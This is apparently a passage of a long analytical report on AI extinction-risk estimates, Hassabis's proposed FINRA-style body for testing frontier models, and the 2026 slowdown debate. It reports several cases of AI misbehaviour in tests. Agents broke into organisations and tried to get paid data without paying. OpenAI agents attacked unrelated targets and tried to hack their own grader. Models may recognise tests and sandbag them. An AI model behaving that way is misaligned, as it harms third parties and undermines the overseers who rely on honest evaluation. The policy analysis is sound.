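Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to hack anything. That view seems reasonable for the break-ins, which happened in tests without the safeguards that protect released models. It is less reassuring about milder misbehaviour, because the Philadelphia model had no instructions to attack anyone. Claude's efforts to reach paid data without paying closely resemble the cinema-ticket example, which was hypothetical when Google DeepMind published it eighteen months earlier.

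The incidents are very weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. There were four break-ins in 481 million transcripts, but in a great many of those transcripts the model had no internet connection and no reason to attack anything. In the British test, where the model had both a connection and a reason, it overstepped in about a fifth of the runs. The rate depends almost entirely on the situation, and nobody knows how often future systems will be in situations like these. Even a reliable rate of small incidents would not be enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on what the system can reach and how quickly people respond.

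The evidence about how quickly people respond is more worrying. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, even though it held all the records. That delay matters little for a spam message or a limited intrusion, but it could be disastrous if an agent had reached the controls of a water system. This slow detection is probably the most important lesson of 2026 about loss of control, and it supports Hassabis's call for better security whether or not his forecast of one or two years is right.

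The incidents provide only indirect evidence about misuse, since no criminal was directing the models. They show that current models can break into real organisations. A malicious user would also need a way past the safeguards on released models, but those safeguards were switched off for these tests.

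## How much "non-zero" tells a listener

Hassabis argues that if the probability of disaster is non-zero, the problem deserves significant resources. Taken literally, this does not follow, because risks of one in a million and one in two are both non-zero but call for very different amounts of effort. The argument can work if he adds assumptions about how large the risk is, how much harm a disaster would do and whether resources can reduce the danger.

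### Literal and conversational meaning

A careful reasoner gives almost any possible event a probability above zero, because a probability that starts at zero can never be revised. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that reflects how well new evidence fits, and zero times anything is zero. Read this way, "non-zero" commits Hassabis to very little. There is also a non-zero chance that an asteroid will end civilisation this year, or that a safety measure will cause the catastrophe its designers wanted to prevent. There isn't enough money to spend heavily on every such possibility.

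People rarely speak so literally. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect speakers to be relevant and informative, and use that expectation to infer what is left unstated. A pilot who announced a "non-zero" chance of a crash would alarm the passengers, even though every flight has one. Similarly, when the head of an AI laboratory calls the risk of disaster non-zero, he seems to mean it is large enough to mention.

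The inference is weaker for Hassabis than for the pilot, because he was answering an interviewer who had asked for his p(doom). "Non-zero" was close to the least he could say without denying the risk. His July 2025 comment that the risk was "probably non-negligible" is much better evidence that he thinks it matters.

Other people use "non-zero" for risks they consider large. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Axios article that used the phrase "non-zero chance" was about the same warnings by Anthropic researchers. A reader who saw only that phrase could not have known that one of them put the odds above 10%.

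Some speakers may choose mild words deliberately. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear to him. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is not evidence about Hassabis in particular.

### What a precaution is worth

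The value of a precaution depends on how far it lowers the probability of a loss:

expected benefit = (probability before − probability after) × size of the loss

Suppose the disaster kills everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,300 if the probability is one in a million, and 83 million if it is 1%. A precaution that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 8.3 million expected deaths.

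The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities. It assumes that a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,300 | 830 | $1.2 million |
| One in 10,000 | 830,000 | 83,000 | $12,000 |
| 1% | 83 million | 8.3 million | $120 |
| 10% | 830 million | 83 million | $12 |
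| 50% | 4.15 billion | 415 million | $2.40 |

Even the first row is a reasonable bargain, since the US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, this precaution would be worth buying if the risk were above about one in eight million. Counting the future generations who would never be born would make the loss larger and the threshold even lower. This helps Hassabis's argument a good deal, because even a low probability of disaster can justify a cheap precaution that works.

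However, he does need a safeguard that works. If the same billion dollars removed only a millionth of the risk, it would save an expected 83 lives if the probability of disaster were 1%, and fewer than one if it were one in 10,000. A high risk that nobody knows how to reduce may be a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't justify spending on any particular safeguard.

Precautions can also lead to deaths by delaying AGI. Suppose AGI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and a precaution delays it by one year. The delay then leads to 6 million deaths. If the precaution removes a tenth of the extinction risk, it saves 8.3 million expected lives when the risk is 1%, but only about 4.2 million when the risk is 0.5%. A listener who hears only that the risk is "non-zero" therefore can't tell whether the precaution would save more lives than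 it loses.

The benefits in this example are invented, but forecasters expect large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes substantial expected gains in health and prosperity, but hardly any in life satisfaction.

Hassabis has supplied some of what his argument needs. His phrase "probably non-negligible" rules out the smallest probabilities. At Stanford in May 2026, he called AI a "species-level transition" that left humanity with "little margin for error" over the next decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). That implies a very large loss and limited time to prevent it. He has said much less about how far spending would lower the risk. Google DeepMind's safety plan lists sensible precautions, but nobody has measured how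 much they reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

### The case for refusing a number

In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave almost the same answer as Hassabis. "It's not zero," she said of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing" (Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Like Hassabis, she had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, and she told Royle it would be irresponsible not to talk about the danger. Her answer is a little more informative than his because she was clearly talking about extinction.

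Ibrahim is just as reluctant to predict a happy future. She rejected Elon Musk's forecast that money won't matter by 2036, saying that nobody can really predict the future. Hassabis is less consistent. He calls percentages for p(doom) nonsense because nobody knows, yet he expects AGI, which is also unprecedented, within two to three years. He could reply that he sees AI research advance every day and has no comparable view of catastrophes. That is a fair distinction, but it is a better reason to give a wide range for p(doom) than to give no estimate.

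Shendruk (2026) makes a fuller case against numbers in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, where she calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that researchers have no agreed method for estimating the probability of extinction without past cases. She argues that averaging many experts' guesses does not help, since it turns many baseless numbers into one. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as fraud using faked videos.

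In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that a percentage implies expertise and evidence that the speaker doesn't have. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Researchers who give odds of extinction have nothing similar, and Gold notes that Hubinger finished college only in 2019. The objection about experience hardly applies to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who has studied neural networks for decades. But Hinton, who gives odds of 10% to 20%, agrees about the evidence. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

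There is good evidence that these guesses are unstable. The median estimate of existential risk among members of the public fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the Forecasting Research Institute rephrased its question. Experts may be steadier, but Shendruk quotes a caveat from a survey of thousands of AI researchers that subject-matter experts have often forecast poorly.

Numbers can also mislead an audience that isn't used to them. Axios explained that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear something closer to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff. Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. An executive who saw that reaction would have a practical reason to avoid percentages, whatever he privately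 believed.

### The case for giving one

The charge of false precision applies mainly to single figures. A person who says "between 1% and 20%" admits they are very unsure, but still tells the listener far more than someone who says "non-zero". In the delay example, that range would be enough to decide, because even its lower end is above the break-even point of about 0.7%.

A decision about a precaution also implies a probability, even if the decision-maker refuses to state one. Suppose a government pays up to $10 million to prevent a death elsewhere but rejects the billion-dollar precaution described above as too expensive. It is then acting as though the risk were below one in eight million. Stating a figure lets others see and challenge that assumption.

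Numbers also make disagreements and changes of mind easier to see. Gold grants that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, although he wants AI company employees to stop publishing theirs. If Hassabis had said 5% in 2025 and 15% in 2026, the public would know that something had alarmed him. He could say "non-zero" in both years even if his estimate had changed greatly.

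It is harder to hold anyone to account for an estimate of extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to check, and if it doesn't, a forecast of 10% may still have been reasonable. But people who make such estimates can also forecast nearer events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of the software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median answer as 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A forecaster who keeps underestimating progress in this way will build up a record that others can inspect, though it would still be only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

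On balance, the critics are right that nobody should treat a p(doom) as a measurement. But a rough order of magnitude is enough for many of the decisions above, and Hassabis could give one while saying how little he trusts it.

### Other people's estimates

Many of his peers have given figures. The table lists recent ones alongside the answers of people who, like Hassabis, avoid a percentage.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Source |
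|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author | Over 95% | "Doom" | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | "Doom" | Shendruk |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | "Doom" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Extinction within three decades | Royle |
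| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Above 0% | "Doom" | Shendruk |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | "Not zero" | Extinction | Royle |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Axios |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Hinton's figure looks higher than Hubinger's but covers a period three times as long. If the danger were the same in every decade, a 10% chance per decade would mean a 27% chance over thirty years, so Hubinger is probably more pessimistic. Amodei's "really, really badly" may include outcomes that humanity survives.

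The similar answers from Hassabis and Ibrahim do not represent a single view across Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist there, did give a number. He saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

A speaker can also be more informative than Hassabis without giving a percentage. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He names the outcome, says it would be permanent and gives a rough period. "Meaningful" also excludes a risk of one in a billion, which "non-zero" allows.

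### What surveys have found

Individual estimates that reach the news tend to be striking ones. Surveys give a broader picture, but they ask very different questions.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public | How likely is AI to cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by various dates? | Median expert: 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
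| MIT and University of Queensland | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | How likely is each of 24 AI risks to cause a catastrophe in the next five years? | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| University College London | Reported in autumn 2025 | Over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries | "What worries you most about AI?" | About 3% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | Median of about 5% |
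| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | June to October 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Highest group median 4.75% |

The London survey seems to contradict the others because it measures researchers' main worries rather than their estimates of risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, which is one of the two dangers Hassabis names. Another 4% mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. The result is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' worries, but only weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

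The MIT and Queensland study produced the most alarming headline. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. But its definition of catastrophe is broad. According to *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), it covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion or a severe intangible harm to civilisation, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify even if it killed nobody.

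Readers also shouldn't add the study's probabilities together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap, because a single cyberattack might involve several of them. The experts were also judging the risks if companies and governments carry on as usual, so precautions could lower the probabilities.

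The two older surveys asked directly about extinction or something close to it, but they predate most of the recent progress in AI. They may also have attracted people who were already worried. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays the complaint that such polls draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. That complaint is about the choice of topic, and the answers could still be accurate.

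In a newer survey, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This does not measure their p(doom), since a researcher might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, or because of job losses.

The 2026 panel is the most useful for judging Hassabis's claim because it gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2050, the figures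 were 1% and 5%. Forecasters thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The experts were not generally pessimistic about AI, as 57.5% of them had said a few weeks earlier that it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

Hassabis expects AGI by late 2029, which is much closer to the rapid future, although his definition covers only mental abilities. The panel's experts mostly expect AGI far later, around 2050. Someone who accepts his timetable and their judgement of the danger should therefore put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 10%. A catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of today's population would kill at least 830 million people, so a 10% chance of one implies at least 83 million expected deaths, the same number implied by a 1% chance of extinction.

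## His July 2026 proposal for a body to test frontier models

In December 2025 Hassabis said that a non-zero risk called for "significant resources and attention", but he did not say how the resources should be used. He gave a detailed answer on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he posted on X. He proposed that the United States create a standards body to test frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, before their developers release them. The DeepMind Institute republished the essay when it opened in September.

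### The argument for acting now

Hassabis starts from his forecast that AGI is a few years away. He expects it to have perhaps ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He writes that frontier models already threaten cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge". Later, developers will have to keep control of AI systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have such cyber abilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats.

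He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He thinks they are not allowing that time and space because companies and countries are racing each other, and the models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. He wants governments to adopt policies that reward responsibility and security as well as innovation.

A standards body could ease this pressure by asking every laboratory for the same extra month of tests, so that none would fall behind the others. Hassabis does not make this argument explicitly, but it is probably the best reason to prefer a shared test to separate promises from each laboratory.

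The case for the body depends only partly on his timetable for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could still want tests for cyberattack abilities, which are a problem now. The timetable matters more for loss of control, and it explains why he told Axios he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of 2026.

### How the body would work

The United States would set up the body as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, and the federal government would oversee it. AI companies would pay most of the cost, which Hassabis expects to be substantial because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power. In the essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but he told Axios that independent members would form a majority. He wanted some of them to be winners of the Turing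 Award, the highest prize in computer science.

A model would go through the process as follows:

1. Its scores on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, pass thresholds that the body has set. This makes it a "Frontier-class" model and its developer a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer shares it with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Labs, which are government research centres, help with tests that bear on national security.
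4. The body may also test how the model behaves as an agent, looking for deception and attempts to get around safety limits.
5. After release, the developer works with the body on any critical weaknesses that come to light.

Sharing a model would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or what would count as a pass. A private organisation can't ban a product on its own authority, so the requirement would need a law, or a government agency willing to enforce the results. He would encourage, but not require, developers to adopt other practices, such as publishing technical details, vetting key staff and paying for enough safety research.

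The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the laboratories and revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer.

The rules could cover American and foreign models, whether closed or downloadable. Models below the thresholds, such as those from many start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis expects developers to want the "Frontier" label for its prestige. That may be true while testing is voluntary. But once a failed test can keep a model off the American market, a developer near the threshold will have a reason to stay below it or to make its model underperform on the benchmarks.

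The most drastic provision, which takes up part of one sentence, would let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. Axios's report and *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) both put this near the top. Hassabis does not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how long it would last. A slowdown would also be much harder to enforce than a 30-day review, during which a developer can carry on building its next model. To check that development had slowed, the body would have to see what the laboratories were training, and Hassabis does not propose giving it that access.

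He describes the American body as a starting point for shared international standards, but he proposes no treaty, timetable or board seats for other governments. Axios reported that he had briefed European officials before publishing the essay.

### The FINRA comparison

Hassabis models his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms and 630,000 registered representatives, according to 张, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees financial markets, reviews changes to those rules. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains that FINRA gets its authority from the SEC, which essentially delegates the oversight of brokers to it.

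A private body funded by industry could pay salaries that a government agency can't match, and private bodies can usually change their tests faster than governments can change regulations. Government oversight would give the body's decisions some force.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who falls under it | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | The few developers of frontier models |
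| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly the AI industry |
| Government overseer | The SEC | The federal government; he names no agency |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority, as he told Axios |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first |
| What it examines | Brokers' conduct | Models' abilities and behaviour before release |

The most important difference is that FINRA membership is compulsory. A broker who dislikes FINRA's rules can't leave and go on selling shares to the public, but an AI developer could leave a voluntary body whenever it disliked a result. FINRA also has 3,000 members, so one broker has little influence over it, while three AI companies that shared the costs equally could each threaten to withdraw a third of the budget.

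Another difference is that FINRA checks whether brokers have followed known rules, whereas examiners of a frontier model would look for abilities that even its developer may not know about. What they find may itself be dangerous. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy make this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the fullest critique of the proposal. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. The three note that FINRA's examiners have never turned up secrets that matter to national security. AI examiners might discover a new way to break into power stations, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

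Amodei has instead proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft. This regulator would have the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's body could eventually keep a failing model off the American market too, so the two men disagree mainly about who should hold that power.

### Why AI companies welcomed it

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised the proposal, as did Altman and Musk, who are usually bitter rivals, Claims Journal reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also approved of it on X, according to 张, though Anthropic later declined to give an official position.

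They had practical reasons to like the proposal. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, Axios reported. To avoid the same problem, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

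A company can plan for a 30-day review before it launches a product, though the review could last longer than Anthropic's negotiations. A sudden order cuts off customers who already depend on the product. So the praise is good evidence that AI companies wanted predictable rules, but much weaker evidence that they would accept strict ones.

### Industry influence

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded examiner to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds, and could switch to another agency if they expected a poor rating. Developers could not switch examiners if there were only one standards body, but that body would still depend on their money.

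Hassabis's answer is the independent majority on the board. FINRA has a similar safeguard, but the Council on Foreign Relations article describes a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. This is a particular danger in AI, where many people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked for a leading laboratory, hold shares in one or may want to work for one.

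The article recommends that AI companies not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", and that the industry pay for shared testing equipment instead. According to the Chinese summary by 刘, the article also proposes tying companies' funding commitments to access to their models. Both changes would fit Hassabis's plan without altering its basic form, and separating the funds would probably protect the examiners better than the board's composition alone.

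Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects more strongly to the leading laboratories' role. In September he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Hassabis's proposal partly meets this complaint by exempting smaller developers and giving open-source representatives a place on the board. However, the existing Frontier Labs would be consulted in developing the first tests, so a newcomer might have to pass tests its competitors had helped design.

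Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in August that delaying releases by even a month would put America's lead over China at serious risk, 张 reported. Hassabis himself has said that the lead is only months, so a month matters. But a wait before release need not interrupt research, and a Chinese frontier model would have to pass the same test to enter the American market.

### American leadership

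The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Hassabis replies in the essay that the United States is well placed to take the first step because of its economic and technical strength. This is a reasonable case for starting there, since most leading laboratories are American and foreign developers want American customers, but it does not show that other countries would accept the result. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would include allied governments and public interest groups from the start, according to 刘.

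Open models are a harder problem. The American government could stop domestic companies from offering a Chinese model that had failed the test, but it could not recall copies already downloaded elsewhere. Hassabis himself warned that dangerous abilities could reach open models by about January 2028. If he is right, open models are probably the biggest gap in the proposal, and only cooperation with the countries where developers build them could close it.

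The article also warns that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis agrees that technologists should not settle these questions alone, but he leaves them out of the body's work. That seems sensible, because a laboratory test can show whether a model helps make a weapon, but not how it will affect employment.

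### Dangers that tests could miss

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks become too easy, and published results often leave out how uncertain they are.

One difficulty is that tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs, and the examiners watch 1,000 runs. The chance that they never see it is about 90% (0.9999^1000). They would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If customers then ran the model a million times a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

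It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test can carry one out, but if it fails, the examiners may have given it poor tools or instructions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

Hassabis's remedies are frequent revision, secret tests, outside auditors, checks for deception, and models that produce reasoning people can read. These measures would improve the tests, but passing them would still not prove that a model is safe. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that a certificate from a single date is inadequate for systems that change afterwards. According to 刘's summary, the article favors continuous supervision.

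A test before release would also have done little to prevent the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, which happened during security tests. Rules about how developers and their partners run such tests, and how quickly they report accidents, would have been more useful.

### What governments and companies have done since

The Trump administration was soon considering a similar plan. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it within a week of the essay. In mid-August, officials described a FINRA-style body to Trump and the big AI companies, 张 reported.

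David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, opposed the proposal. He compared a government regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He preferred a voluntary scheme like the film industry's age ratings, which he credited with preventing more intrusive government action. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run either body.

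Zuckerberg raised his objections when Trump called him in the week of 17 August. He argued that the people Trump appointed should share his light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to scrap the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The administration had drafted an executive order to create the body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Duprey's *Gang of 3* (2026) described separate calls to the White House by Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and said the proposed federal body had "quietly disappeared". If that account is right, Musk had turned against federal oversight within two months of praising Hassabis's plan. The reports do not establish which call, if any, was decisive.

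The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. On 15 September, the day before the DeepMind Institute opened, OpenAI confirmed the work and said the idea had come from Hassabis's proposal.

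By late September the companies had a tentative name for the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They were considering well-known figures to lead it, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

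李 reported that the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, a job that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does in part. The group also did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Stan (2026) added in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

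This plan is much weaker than the one in Hassabis's essay. The authority would lack the government oversight that gives FINRA its force, and members could leave if they disliked its decisions. Its rules for reporting incidents may be an improvement, because they would address the delays and accidents of 2026 more directly than a test before release.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical, Stan reported. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an older industry group whose founders include the same three companies, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to respond to public concern. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

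Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give the government a far larger role. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI models, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and specify the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. This would reduce the industry's influence over the rules, but the government would still need reliable tests to assign each model a level.

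## Whether to slow down: the argument of September 2026

Critics of AI companies often object that someone who thinks AGI could end in disaster should not be building it. Hassabis has answered that he would like the whole industry to slow down, but that this would take coordination. In September 2026 the heads of three rival laboratories said they wanted to slow down too, which made it harder for him to give only that answer.

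### The week of the launch

On 12 September, four days before the institute opened, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he was alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

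He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support, because they would be legally difficult.
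3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and work out how each side could verify that the other was complying.

Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of models, though Constantin's launch report described him as calling for slower releases. A company that only delayed its releases could keep developing stronger models and using them internally, and several of the accidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but not to stop training models altogether.

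Amodei's rivals replied within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not list on the stock market in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis posted at 7 p.m. Eastern time, nine hours after Amodei, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward". "The details need working through," he added, "but the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment."

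This clearly supports slowing down in principle, but it commits Hassabis to very little. He did not say how much slower companies should go, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that refused. He also made no promise on Google's behalf.

Sacks, the former Trump adviser who had opposed a government regulator, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. Government support for Amodei's second step looked doubtful. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI.

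On Monday 14 September, Bilal Chughtai wrote on X that he had recently resigned from Hassabis's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, where he had worked on making AGI safe. "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all," he wrote, adding that time to prevent this might be running out. He had left in July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), so Hassabis was still chief executive when he resigned.

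Chughtai gave no probability, and "has the potential" is no more precise than Hassabis's "non-zero". He also said he was very worried about the course AI development would take by default, but still hopeful that it could go safely, according to 箫雨 (2026), in *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工*. By then he worked at BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety. A second Google DeepMind researcher, Josh Engels, had resigned and warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

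Two resignations are weak evidence of what most of the laboratory's staff believe, because people who leave in protest are unlikely to be typical. But Chughtai's warning is harder to dismiss than an outsider's, because he had seen the laboratory's safety work from the inside.

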